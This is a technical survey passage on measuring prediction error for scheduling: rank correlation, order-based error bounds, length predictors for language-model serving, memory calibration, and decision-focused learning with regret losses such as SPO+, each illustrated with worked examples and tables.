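Suppose a machine has three jobs to run one at a time, lasting 1, 2 and 10 hours. If it runs them from shortest to longest, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 hours. The total completion time is the sum of these, 17 hours, which is the lowest possible.

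A predictor with a much lower MSE can produce a worse schedule. One that predicts 3, 4 and 20 hours has an MSE of 36, but it puts the jobs in the right order, so the total is still 17. Another that predicts 2.1, 1.9 and 10 hours has an MSE of about 0.4, but it puts the 2-hour job first, which raises the total to 18.

A rank-based score avoids this by comparing only the order of the predictions with the order of the outcomes. The usual one is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between job $i$'s predicted and actual rank among $n$ jobs, and there are no ties, it is

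$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A perfect order scores 1 and a fully reversed one scores −1. Here the first predictor scores 1 and the second 0.5.

Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) used this score alongside MAE in *LEAP* to study whether schedulers need precise answer lengths. Their predictor, LEAP, reuses the language model's internal state after it has processed the prompt. A linear formula with 4,097 parameters predicts the length from this state and runs on the CPU while the GPU continues its work.

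The table compares predicting the length of a response once with refreshing the prediction as the model writes. It covers LEAP and an earlier predictor, TRAIL, on two collections of chatbot conversations. Mean absolute error (MAE) is in tokens.

| Predictor and data | MAE, predicted once | MAE, refreshed | Change in mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, ShareGPT | 245 | 167 | +12.9% |
| TRAIL, LMSYS | 171 | 109 | +9.2% |
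| LEAP, ShareGPT | 155 | 142 | +9.4% |
| LEAP, LMSYS | 112 | 104 | +8.4% |

Refreshing made the predictions more accurate but the service slower in all four cases. The response times include the work of making the extra predictions, so the added accuracy may still have saved some time, but less than the extra predictions took.

Better ranking does help when prediction adds almost no overhead, as Yan and colleagues found in another test that left this overhead out. When they moved LEAP from the LMSYS conversations to non-English requests, its rank correlation was only 0.498. Updating the formula as answers finished raised the correlation to 0.820 and reduced the simulated mean response time by 6 per cent at moderate overload and 11 per cent at heavier overload.

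Yan and colleagues' results give little support for training a predictor on order, even when the scheduler needs only an order. They tested LTR, which learns to rank requests, and SSJF, which learns to predict their lengths. Both process the prompt with a separate text model of roughly the same size. Across nine combinations of language model and data, their rank correlations never differed by more than 0.02, and SSJF had the higher one in six. LEAP, which minimises squared error on the square root of the length, ranked requests better than both in all nine. The information available to the predictor apparently mattered more than whether its loss was based on ranks.

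### Error measures that come with a guarantee

Spearman's correlation doesn't measure how much delay a wrong order causes. If three jobs take 1, 2 and 10 hours and run one at a time, shortest first, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 hours. Swapping the 1-hour and 2-hour jobs adds 1 hour to the sum of their completion times. Swapping the 2-hour and 10-hour jobs makes the jobs finish after 1, 11 and 13 hours, which adds 8 hours. Both wrong orders have a correlation of 0.5 with the shortest-first order.

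Theorists have looked for error measures that limit the damage a bad prediction can do. They judge an algorithm by its competitive ratio, the largest ratio between its total completion time and the shortest achievable total. Without predictions, the lowest possible competitive ratio is 2. Round-robin achieves it by dividing the machine equally among unfinished jobs.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) measures prediction error as the sum of absolute errors, $\eta=\sum_j|p_j-y_j|$, where $p_j$ is the actual length of job $j$ and $y_j$ is its predicted length. The argument considers jobs in pairs. The job that runs first delays the other by its own length, so running the longer one first adds the difference between their lengths to the total delay. The predictions can reverse a pair only if the errors for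 the two jobs add up to at least that difference. Each of the $n$ jobs belongs to $n-1$ pairs, so the total increase is at most $(n-1)\eta$. If every job lasts at least one unit of time, running jobs from shortest to longest predicted length has a competitive ratio of at most $1+2\eta/n$.

This bound has no upper limit when the predictions are very bad. Kumar and colleagues therefore give a share $\lambda$ of the machine to the job with the shortest predicted length and divide the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. The competitive ratio is then at most

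$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{2\eta}{n}\right),\;\frac{2}{1-\lambda}\right\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.75$, the total completion time is never more than 8 times the best possible, however bad the predictions are. If the predicted order is right, it is at most $(1+\lambda)/(2\lambda)$, or about 1.17, times the best possible, so protecting against bad predictions can add up to about 17 per cent to the total completion time.

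Im, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, asked what makes a prediction good. According to Lindermayr and Megow (2022), in *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, Im and colleagues objected that the sum of absolute errors distinguishes poorly between good and bad predictions, and that multiplying it by $n$ can greatly overstate the harm. They wanted a measure that grows as more predictions become wrong and is at least as large as the difference between the best total completion times for the predicted and the actual lengths. The sum of absolute errors fails the second requirement. For the predictions of 3, 4 and 20 hours, the best total is 37 for the predicted lengths and 17 for the actual ones, a difference of 20, but the absolute errors add up to only 14.

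The measure that Im and colleagues proposed is

$$\nu=\mathrm{OPT}\bigl(\max\{p_j,y_j\}\bigr)-\mathrm{OPT}\bigl(\min\{p_j,y_j\}\bigr),$$

where OPT is the best total completion time for a set of jobs. The first set takes the longer of the actual and predicted lengths for each job, and the second takes the shorter. Their randomised algorithm has an expected competitive ratio of at most

$$\min\left\{1+\lambda+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda^{3}}\log\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\frac{\nu}{\mathrm{OPT}},\;\frac{2}{\lambda}\right\}$$

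for sufficiently small $\lambda$, which here is a setting for caution instead of a share of the machine. Perfect predictions give a ratio close to 1, but the factor multiplying the error grows quickly as $\lambda$ shrinks.

Lindermayr and Megow objected that $\nu$ still counts errors that have no effect on the schedule. If $n$ jobs last 1, 2, and so on up to $n$ hours, and each prediction is one hour too short, the predicted order is correct, but the sum of absolute errors is $n$ and $\nu$ is $n(n+1)/2$. Both measures can also be far too low. Suppose 99 one-hour jobs are predicted correctly, but a 10,000-hour job is predicted to take zero hours. The long job goes first and adds about 990,000 hours to the total completion time, but the sum of absolute errors is 10,000 and $\nu$ is about 10,100.

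Their own measure adds up the cost of every pair that the predictions put in the wrong order:

$$\eta^S=\sum_{\text{reversed pairs}}\bigl(\text{longer length}-\text{shorter length}\bigr).$$

By the pairwise argument above, this is exactly the time that following the predicted order adds to the best total. The table shows the measures for the two predictors from the example and for a third that swaps the 2-hour and 10-hour jobs.

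| Predictions for 1, 2 and 10 hours | MSE | Spearman | Sum of absolute errors | $\nu$ | $\eta^S$ | Total completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 20 | 36 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| 2.1, 1.9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1 | 18 |
| 1, 6.1, 5.9 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 8 | 25 |

Only the last measure ranks the three predictors by the schedules they produce. The first predictor scores worst on MSE, the sum of absolute errors and $\nu$.

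If $\lambda$ is again the share of the machine that follows the predicted order, Lindermayr and Megow guarantee a competitive ratio of at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{\eta^S}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right),\;\frac{2}{1-\lambda}\right\}.$$

The protection against bad predictions is the same as Kumar and colleagues', but the first term now contains the actual cost of the wrong order. The guarantee also holds when some jobs matter more than others, if each pair's cost accounts for the jobs' weights. For jobs that arrive over time on several identical machines, the ratio is at least 2 even with perfect predictions, because running jobs in order of length is no longer optimal.

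All of these measures assume that the goal is a low total completion time. *Competitive Fair Scheduling with Predictions* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead minimises the largest stretch, which is a job's time from arrival to completion divided by its length. This prevents the scheduler from making long jobs wait indefinitely behind short ones. Its error measure is the largest factor by which any prediction is wrong, and its basic guarantee worsens with the cube of that factor. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave $\eta^S$ unchanged, but if the predictions had been perfect, it would raise this error to ten.

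### How many answers fit in memory

Knowing the correct order of requests isn't enough to decide how much memory to reserve. If a server predicts 100, 200 and 1,000 tokens for answers that turn out ten times as long, it starts them in the right order but can run out of memory before they finish.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAPS* why underprediction is worse for memory than overprediction. When the server underpredicts, it admits more requests than it can hold and has to interrupt some of them when the memory fills up. Those answers stall, and requests behind them wait longer. Overprediction leaves some memory unused, but modern servers limit the waste by allocating memory in small blocks as an answer grows.

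In their system, MAPS, a small language model on the user's device predicts the length while the server reads the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the longest answer that several models had given to each prompt, which should have made it cautious. They report how often its predictions were nevertheless too short, and by how many tokens at worst:

| Prediction | Underpredicted | Largest underprediction |
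|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 503 |
| Original plus 10% | 56% | 501 |
| Calibrated upper bound | 9% | 377 |

Adding 10 per cent to each prediction did little because it adds the fewest tokens to the shortest predictions, which can have the largest errors. The largest underprediction fell by only 2 tokens, so the request with the new maximum must have had a prediction of about 20 tokens or fewer, for an answer of more than 500.

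MAPS calibrates its predictions from the 500 most recently completed requests. For each, it records how many tokens the answer ran past the prediction, or zero if the prediction was long enough. It then adds the 451st smallest of these shortfalls to each new prediction. If new requests resemble recent ones, at least 90 per cent of answers should fit within the resulting bound, which is consistent with the 9 per cent underprediction rate. The largest error fell by 126 tokens, which suggests that MAPS adds about that many tokens to each prediction.

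The method sets the margin from observed errors, but like any uniform margin, it adds the same number of tokens to the estimate for a one-line translation as to the estimate for an essay. Because every waiting request gets the same margin, calibration can correct the memory estimates without changing the order of the shortest-first queue.

Zhang and colleagues tested MAPS with two GPUs generating answers, one with less memory. MAPS reduced average response time by 42.6 per cent compared with three existing serving systems. Much of the reduction came from sending requests to suitable GPUs and running short ones first. Removing only the calibration raised average response time by 18.4 per cent and the 99th percentile by 14.3 per cent, which is better evidence for the value of the upper bounds than the comparison with other systems.

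A version of MAPS given every answer's true length had a slightly higher average response time than the version using predicted lengths, although its slowest responses were faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exact memory requirements restricted long requests to fewer GPUs. As in the backfilling simulations, a wrong prediction can sometimes compensate for a limitation of the scheduling rule.

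### Planning for the longest or the shortest answer

A server could go further and reserve enough memory for the longest answer considered possible. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of the delay this can cause. A server has room for 10 tokens and receives five requests, each with a one-token prompt and an answer of between 1 and 4 tokens. All five answers turn out to be 1 token long. With perfect predictions, the server would run all five requests together, and their completion times would add up to 5. If it reserves room for 4-token answers, it can run only two at a time, and the completion times are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, or 9 in total.

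Chen and colleagues compare two policies for when a predictor gives only a range for the output length, from $\ell$ to $u$ tokens. The first reserves memory for $u$ tokens, so it never runs out. The second starts by assuming $\ell$ tokens. If memory is about to run out, it cancels the requests with the lowest known minimum lengths, records how many tokens each had produced as its new minimum, and restarts them later.

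They measure each policy against a scheduler that knows all the lengths and runs the shortest answers first. With $\alpha=\ell/u$ and a large memory, the worst-case ratio for the first policy is between

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

For the second policy, the ratio grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the longest possible answer is ten times the shortest, the first policy's ratio is between about 21 and 55. The second policy's ratio is then at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\approx2.9$ in the simplified case Chen and colleagues use for their proof, where prompts take no memory and the shortest answer is one token.

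This seems to contradict the case for upper bounds in MAPS because the two studies assume different penalties for prediction errors. In Chen and colleagues' model, a cancelled request loses the tokens it has produced and can start again with no other penalty. Underprediction therefore does fairly little harm, as on a supercomputer that corrects an expired runtime prediction and lets the job continue. On a real server, interruptions can also stall users' answers and cause delays elsewhere. The upper bound in MAPS is also less extreme, since one answer in ten can exceed it.

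Memory can also change the best order. Suppose that one request has an 8,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, and another has a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer. The first finishes in fewer steps but uses about nine times as much memory over its run, measured by adding up the tokens it holds at each step. Ranking by answer length puts the first request ahead even though it leaves much less room for others. Li and colleagues derived a priority rule that accounts for prompt processing, memory access and memory use together. They proved that it minimises the total cost of waiting in a simplified model where the scheduler knows the answer lengths.

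### One prompt, many possible lengths

Length predictors usually learn from the length of one observed answer per prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) argues that a single length is the wrong target, because length is random even for a fixed prompt. A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a short answer one time and a very long one the next.

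The researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For the average prompt, the 90th percentile of answer length was 4.6 times the median and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. They attribute the long tail to differences in how likely the model is to stop. For example, it is very unlikely to stop between the opening and closing brackets of a structured data file.

A lognormal distribution fitted the lengths adequately for only 60 per cent of prompts. A log-t distribution, which has a heavier tail, did so for 91 per cent even with its tail parameter fixed in advance. Their predictor reads the prompt and estimates the two remaining parameters. The scheduler then ranks requests by a quantity called tail inflated expectation, or TIE:

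$$\text{TIE}=E[X]+\beta\,\text{CVaR}_{0.9}[X].$$

Here $X$ is the answer length, cut off at the server's maximum, and $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is the average length of the longest tenth of possible answers. Without the cut-off, the log-t distribution would have an infinite mean. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows, since a long answer delays more requests when more are waiting.

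Suppose that request A always produces 300 tokens, while request B produces 100 tokens nine times in ten and 1,900 otherwise. B has the lower mean, at 280 tokens, but the longest tenth of its outputs average 1,900. Adding $\beta=0.1$ times the longest-tenth average to each request's mean gives A a score of 330 and B a score of 470, so A goes first.

Running A first would be a mistake if those distributions were exactly right and one machine ran the two requests in turn. The expected total completion time would be 880 steps, compared with 860 for running B first. In general, the request with the shortest expected length should go first in this setting. The researchers justify the tail term by pointing out that the predicted distributions contain errors, and that mistaking a long request for a short one delays everything behind it.

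They measured latency per token, which is a request's total time divided by the number of tokens in its answer. Like slowdown on a supercomputer, this measure depends heavily on how long short requests wait. At 100 requests per second, TIE reduced latency per token by a factor of 4.7 compared with serving requests in order of arrival, and by a factor of 2.3 compared with LTR, the best competing method. The next table shows the effect of changing parts of the method.

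| Distribution | Ranking score | Average latency per token | Time to finish 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-t | Expectation plus tail, adaptive $\beta$ | 0.67 s | 98 s |
| Log-t | Expectation plus tail, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.72 s | 105 s |
| Log-t | Expectation only | 0.75 s | 109 s |
| Lognormal | Expectation plus tail, adaptive $\beta$ | 1.63 s | 142 s |

LTR's latency was about 1.55 seconds per token, so ranking by the expectation of the log-t distribution accounted for most of the improvement. The tail term reduced latency by a further 11 per cent. With a lognormal distribution instead, the full method did no better than LTR.

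The last column comes from a test in which the researchers submitted 10,000 prompts at once and timed the first 3,000 answers. TIE produced these 1.42 times as fast as LTR, which the researchers describe as higher throughput. But a scheduler can finish the first 3,000 sooner by running requests with shorter answers first, so the result doesn't show that TIE would finish all 10,000 sooner.

The results are consistent with ordering requests by a single predicted number, since TIE itself reduces each distribution to one number. A model trained with squared error on one answer per prompt also targets the expected length, but a few very long answers make that mean hard to learn from such data. The researchers trained TIE on 20 answers to each of 45,000 prompts and the competing methods on one answer to each of 900,000, so some of TIE's advantage may come from the repeated answers.

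Yan and colleagues later found no such advantage on their own server. They used each predictor's lengths in the same scheduling rule, which ranked requests by predicted remaining length. The average latency per token was 78 milliseconds with TIE's predictor, 76 with LTR and 64 with LEAP, compared with 251 when requests were served in order of arrival. The comparison therefore tested TIE's length predictions but not its tail term.

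## Training on the cost of the finished schedule

Most of the scores so far penalize each prediction separately, so they miss effects such as one late surgery delaying the next. In decision-focused learning, the scheduler instead builds a schedule from the predictions during training, and the cost of that schedule is the loss.

The usual loss is regret, which is the cost of the schedule built from the predictions minus the cost of the best schedule in hindsight. Let $y$ be the actual durations, $\hat y$ the predicted ones, $z(\cdot)$ the schedule that the scheduler builds from a set of durations, and $C(z,y)$ the cost of schedule $z$ when the tasks take $y$. Then

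$$\text{regret}(\hat y,y)=C\bigl(z(\hat y),y\bigr)-C\bigl(z(y),y\bigr).$$

Regret is zero whenever the predictions lead to the best schedule, however inaccurate they are. Lindermayr and Megow's order-based error is a regret of this kind for jobs that run one at a time.

### A machine that stops at hour 5

*Learning From Scenarios for Repairable Stochastic Scheduling* (van den Houten, Freydell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A machine has two jobs to run and is unavailable from hour 5 to hour 10. Job A takes 4 hours. Job B takes 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 hours with equal probability. A job that can't finish by hour 5 has to wait until hour 10. The operator keeps to the planned order, starts each job as soon as it fits, and wants both jobs done as early as possible.

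If A goes first, B always starts at hour 10, and the work ends at hour 15 on average. If B goes first and takes 5 hours or less, A runs from hour 10 to hour 14. But if B takes 6 or 7 hours, it has to start at hour 10 instead, and A then ends at hour 20 or 21. With B first, the work ends at hour 16.6 on average, so A should go first.

A scheduler that receives the mean of 5 hours puts B first, since B would fit exactly at that length. The table compares this prediction with others.

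| Predicted hours for B | First job | MSE | Average finish | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | A | 4.25 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| 4.9 | B | 2.01 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| 5.0 | B | 2.00 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| 5.1 | A | 2.01 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | A | 227 | 15.0 | 0.2 |

Predictions of 4.9 and 5.1 hours have the same MSE, but the first has nine times the regret. Predicting the mean gives the lowest MSE but leads to the worse order. No cost ratio describes this problem well, because predictions of 3.5 and 5.1 hours both lead to the better order, and only predictions between 4 and 5 hours lead to the worse one.

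### Why regret is hard to train on

To train a neural network or similar model, a program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters a small amount in the direction that lowers it. In the example, raising the prediction from 4.5 to 4.6 leaves the order unchanged, so regret stays the same and the program has no direction in which to move the parameters. Just above 5, regret drops by 1.6 hours. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the same pattern for any problem with a linear cost and a fixed set of possible decisions: regret is constant across all predictions that lead to the same decision, and can jump where the decision changes.

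Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, devised a substitute loss that does have a slope. They consider decisions whose cost is a sum, such as the total travel time of a route. Let $c$ list the actual time on each road and $\hat c$ the predicted time. A route $w$ has a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for each other road, $S$ is the set of possible routes, and $w^*(c)$ is the fastest. The substitute, called SPO+, is

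$$\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

The loss is never smaller than the regret. It is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum of the loss that is higher than the global minimum.

Suppose there are only two routes, route 1 takes 20 minutes and route 2 takes 30, and the model predicts that route 2 is $d$ minutes slower. The regret is 10 if $d$ is negative and 0 if it is positive, while SPO+ simplifies to $\max(0,\,10-2d)$. The SPO+ loss is 12 if the model predicts that route 2 is a minute faster, and 8 if it predicts that route 2 is a minute slower. The loss keeps falling as $d$ increases, until it reaches zero at $d = 5$, half the real gap, and stays there.

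In simulated shortest-path problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that this training helped more as their model described the data less accurately. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ produced better routes than random forests, which are much more flexible.

They also proved that, given full knowledge of the distribution, minimising SPO+ minimises regret if the costs are continuous and symmetric about their mean. Durations are usually skewed, and a model trained with SPO+ can then lead to the wrong decision. Suppose route 1 takes 20 minutes on four trips in five and 80 minutes on the fifth, and nothing in the data predicts the slow trips, while route 2 always takes 30. Route 1 averages 32 minutes, so route 2 is better. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that route 1 is 5 minutes faster. A model trained on squared error would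 predict 32 and 30 minutes, which leads to the correct choice.

Squared error works here because, as Liu explains, the best decision depends only on the means of the uncertain terms when the cost is their sum and the possible decisions are fixed. Training on regret helps in such problems mainly when the model can't represent the means accurately.

### Schedules that need repair

Elmachtoub and Grigas's method assumes that the uncertain numbers affect only the cost of a decision. In most schedules, a duration also determines which plans are possible. If job B takes 6 hours, it cannot run before the outage as planned, and somebody has to revise the schedule.

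*Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2022) extends regret to such cases. Post-hoc regret is the cost of the repaired plan minus the cost of the best plan in hindsight, plus a penalty for making the repair. The repair rule and the penalty depend on the application, so someone still has to write a penalty by hand, though for changes in the schedule instead of errors in each duration.

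A badly chosen repair penalty can distort training. With no penalty, training does little to discourage solutions that break the constraints. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) includes a test without a repair penalty on a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a capacity. One decision-focused method had about the same regret as an ordinary model, but all of its proposed solutions exceeded the capacity, compared with 72 per cent of the ordinary model's. The decision-focused method's MSE was about 10,000 times as high as the ordinary model's.

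Van den Houten and colleagues applied post-hoc regret to uncertain task durations. During training, they drew many predictions from a normal distribution instead of using a single number, so that the average regret would have a slope. In the example, if the distribution is centred on 4.8 hours, some draws exceed 5 and result in A going first. Raising the centre increases the share of these draws and lowers the average regret.

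They tested this on standard project-scheduling problems with 30 and 90 tasks, and on factory-based problems with 40 to 480 tasks. The repair rule postponed tasks that could not start on time, with a penalty for each unit of delay. They compared decision-focused learning with planning on average durations and with stochastic programming, which looks for the plan with the lowest average cost over many sampled outcomes.

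Stochastic programming was significantly better on the 30-task projects when the penalty was large, and often found plans that needed no repairs. Decision-focused learning was significantly better on the larger problems when the penalty was small, partly because those problems were hard to solve with stochastic programming. After three hours, its plans were still about 30 per cent from proven optimality on average.

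These durations came from simulated normal distributions, so the tests don't cover tasks with skewed durations. Each task also had a single learned duration, with no information about the individual case, whereas a hospital would want a different prediction for each patient.

A more basic limitation is that planning from one predicted duration per task may never produce the best plan. Liu describes examples with uncertain constraints in which no single set of predicted values leads to the best decision. Stochastic programming avoids this problem by planning for many outcomes at once.

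In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) leave out the repair step because it is often specific to one problem. They train on two penalties, one for predictions that allow an impossible plan and one for predictions that rule out the best plan. A single weight balances the two, much as a cost ratio does for a single duration.

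### Penalties taken from the best decision

The other obstacle is computing time, because training on SPO+ requires solving an optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data. With 900 examples and 100 passes, that is 90,000 problems, plus 900 to find the best decisions in hindsight. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) avoids nearly all of this computation by adding three components to an ordinary squared or absolute error.

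The first is normalisation, which rescales the predicted and actual values to vectors of length 1 before comparing them, because doubling every predicted travel time doesn't change which route is fastest. This needs no solver runs.

The second is a one-sided penalty whose direction depends on the best decision. If a road is on the fastest route, only overpredicting its travel time can make the scheduler avoid it, so the penalty applies only to overpredictions. For every other road, it applies only to underpredictions. Suppose two routes actually take 20 and 30 minutes. Predictions of 15 and 40 have an MSE of 62.5 but no penalty, because both errors favor the faster route. Predictions of 26 and 24 have a lower MSE, 36, but they lead to the wrong choice, and both errors are penalized. The solver has to find the best decision once for each example, unless it is already known.

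With quantile loss, a manager chooses one asymmetry for all tasks. Training on the cost of the finished schedule can penalise overestimates of a road's travel time on one day and underestimates on another, depending on whether the fastest route used that road.

The third component gives more weight to examples where errors led to costly decisions. Schutte and colleagues train a baseline model, then divide its regret on each example by its ordinary loss on that example. They use the result as the example's weight in a second round of training. Examples with no regret receive the average weight, so they still affect training. This takes one more solver run per example, or 1,800 in total instead of 90,900.

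In small tests with absolute error as the base, the three components together reduced regret by 36 to 67 per cent compared with MSE and came close to SPO+ on each problem. Part of this reduction came from switching from squared to absolute error. On the shortest-path problem, that change alone reduced regret by 23 per cent, and adding the three components brought the reduction to 36 per cent.

The next table covers larger problems. It sets absolute error with the first two components against whichever version of SPO+ had the lowest regret. Regret is scaled so that a model trained on MSE has a regret of 1.

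| Problem | Two components: regret | Time | SPO+: regret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing, 20 stops | 0.41 | 21 s | 0.40 | 3,604 s |
| Vehicle routing, 40 stops | 0.31 | 12 s | 0.29 | 3,633 s |
| Travelling salesperson, 100 stops | 0.28 | 22 s | 0.11 | 3,603 s |
| Travelling salesperson, 1,000 stops | 0.58 | 280 s | 0.31 | 3,790 s |
| Knapsack, 500 generated items | 0.62 | 16 s | 0.57 | 101 s |
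| Knapsack, 1,000 houses | 0.98 | 94 s | 0.77 | 294 s |

On vehicle routing, the faster loss gives almost the same regret as SPO+ in well under a hundredth of the time. On the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of all the stops), it is also much faster than SPO+ but gives about twice as much regret.

The times leave out finding the best decisions for the training examples, which Schutte and colleagues assume are known. Solving all the training examples once took more than an hour for vehicle routing with 40 stops and the 1,000-stop tours. SPO+ needs the same decisions, so the omission doesn't favour either method in the table. But a company would have to add that time to the 12 seconds, because its records contain the routes its drivers took, which are seldom the best in hindsight.

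None of these tests uses recorded durations. In the shortest-path, salesperson and vehicle-routing problems, the predicted link costs could represent travel times, but the data are synthetic. The knapsack problems predict item values. The uncertain values never affect whether a plan is feasible, so the results don't extend directly to operating rooms or maintenance windows.

The weak result on houses may matter more for those uses. Schutte and colleagues suspect it arises because one shared model predicts each house's value from that house's own features. Their losses worked well on the generated knapsack problem, where a common set of features determines all the values. Like the house model, predictors of surgery times and software upgrades predict each task from its own features.

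In *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) reduce computing time in another way, by running the solver only occasionally during training and using a simple loss in between. On two types of problem, this matched or improved on existing decision-focused methods with far fewer solver runs.

### A competition that measured accuracy and cost

Training on the cost of the finished schedule is necessary because accurate forecasts do not always produce cheap schedules. Abolghasemi and Bean (2022), in *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, compared forecast accuracy with schedule cost using a competition at Monash University in Australia. The forecasts were of energy, not durations. Teams predicted the electricity use of six buildings and the output of six solar installations for a month, then scheduled classes and batteries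 to minimise the electricity bill. The bill included a charge that grew with the square of the month's peak load.

Abolghasemi and Bean ran six teams' forecasts and two of their own through the same scheduling program. The table shows four of the eight, along with the actual values.

| Forecast | MAE of net load | Cost of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 0 | $32,494 |
| LGBM2 | 59 | $34,216 |
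| SZU | 68 | $35,040 |
| Bean | 78 | $34,252 |
| EVERGi | 90 | $34,282 |

The most accurate of the eight forecasts, LGBM2, also gave the cheapest schedule. But SZU's schedule cost over $750 more than Bean's or EVERGi's, even though its forecast was more accurate. Abolghasemi and Bean report a correlation of 0.90 between MAE and cost, but they included the actual values as a ninth forecast. Without that extreme point, the correlation is about 0.60.

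Whether forecasting too low or too high cost more depended on the test. Among the competition forecasts, cost was strongly correlated with how far they fell below the actual load and hardly at all with how far they rose above it. Abolghasemi and Bean explain that the scheduler may place too many activities in a period whose load it underestimates, which raises the peak. When they instead made forecasts by scaling all the actual values up or down by 50 per cent, the high forecast led to a schedule costing $36,338 and the low one to a schedule costing $34,204. A constant percentage error keeps the peaks at the right times, so it affects the schedule differently from a forecast that misses one afternoon's peak.

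Some of the cost differences may come from the scheduler. It ran for a week on each forecast and usually still couldn't prove that its schedule was the best. For the actual values, the remaining gap was 5.2 per cent, or about $1,700, which is more than the difference between the cheapest and most expensive competition schedules. Training directly on this scheduler's regret would require running it thousands of times, which isn't feasible when each run takes a week.

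Prediction accuracy can be more closely related to cost. In *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025), the scheduler knew how long each job would take but had to predict its type, which determined its priority. Regret fell steadily as the predictions became more accurate.

### When the scheduler or its costs change

A model trained on regret learns predictions that suit one scheduler with one set of costs. Suppose the outage in the two-job example moves to hours 7 to 12. Job B now always fits before the outage, and putting B first ends the work at hour 14.2 on average, compared with 15.4 for A first. A model that learned to predict 5.1 hours for B would make the right choice, but one that learned to predict 20 hours would still put A first. Both models had the same regret before the outage moved, so training on regret would not have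 favoured the first.

A hospital's costs can change, and so can its calendar. If the hospital revised its overtime price, it would have to retrain a regret-based model, but not one that predicts the whole distribution of durations.

Researchers have proposed ways to make such models adapt. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) updates the model after each decision, once the actual costs are known, and proves performance guarantees for changing conditions. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) trains for a range of possible future objectives, using the fact that many models do equally well on the current one. Its tests include treating cancer and managing low blood pressure, but not scheduling. In both approaches, someone must still notice the change or anticipate its range.

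A second objection is that the predictions stop making sense as durations. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two roads whose travel times depend on a single feature. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the road predicted to be faster is often the slower one. Lines fitted to minimize regret cross in the right place and lead to no wrong choices on the training data, but they "do not remotely approximate the data". A nurse could not use such a prediction for a surgery to tell a family when to return, or notice that it was wrong.

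Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining regret with squared error. In the two-job example, a small weight on squared error would favour a prediction just above 5 hours over one of 20, and that prediction would also work after the outage moved. A hospital could instead keep a separate, ordinary predictor for staff and patients, but it would then have to maintain two models.

The strongest theoretical objection to training on cost applies even if conditions stay the same. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared choosing a distribution's parameters by standard statistical estimation with choosing them to minimise past decision costs. Estimating first gives lower regret if the assumed family of distributions includes the true one and there is enough data, but minimising past costs gives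 lower regret if the family is wrong. The experiments included newsvendor problems, so the result applies to reserving time for a single task. If surgery times are lognormal, a hospital should fit the lognormal distribution and then calculate the quantile it needs, but if they only look lognormal and the tail is wrong, fitting to the cost can compensate for the mistake.

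## When the cost ratio is unknown or changes

A model trained with quantile loss at the 0.75 level suits a hospital where a minute of overrun costs three times as much as an idle minute. If that ratio changes, the hospital has to retrain the model for a different quantile. The main alternative is to forecast the whole distribution of durations, then choose the scheduled time using that day's costs.

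### One forecast, several scheduled times

Suppose a model predicts that an operation's duration follows the lognormal distribution from the first section, with a median of 100 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4. The forecast is the same on all three days in the table, and only the prices differ.

| Day | Cost of overrun : cost of idle time | Quantile | Time to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
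| Normal day | 1.5 : 1 | 0.60 | 111 minutes |
| Busy day, with more patients booked into the same room | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 140 minutes |
| Busy day, with a long waiting list and an evening team already on duty | 1 : 1.5 | 0.40 | 90 minutes |

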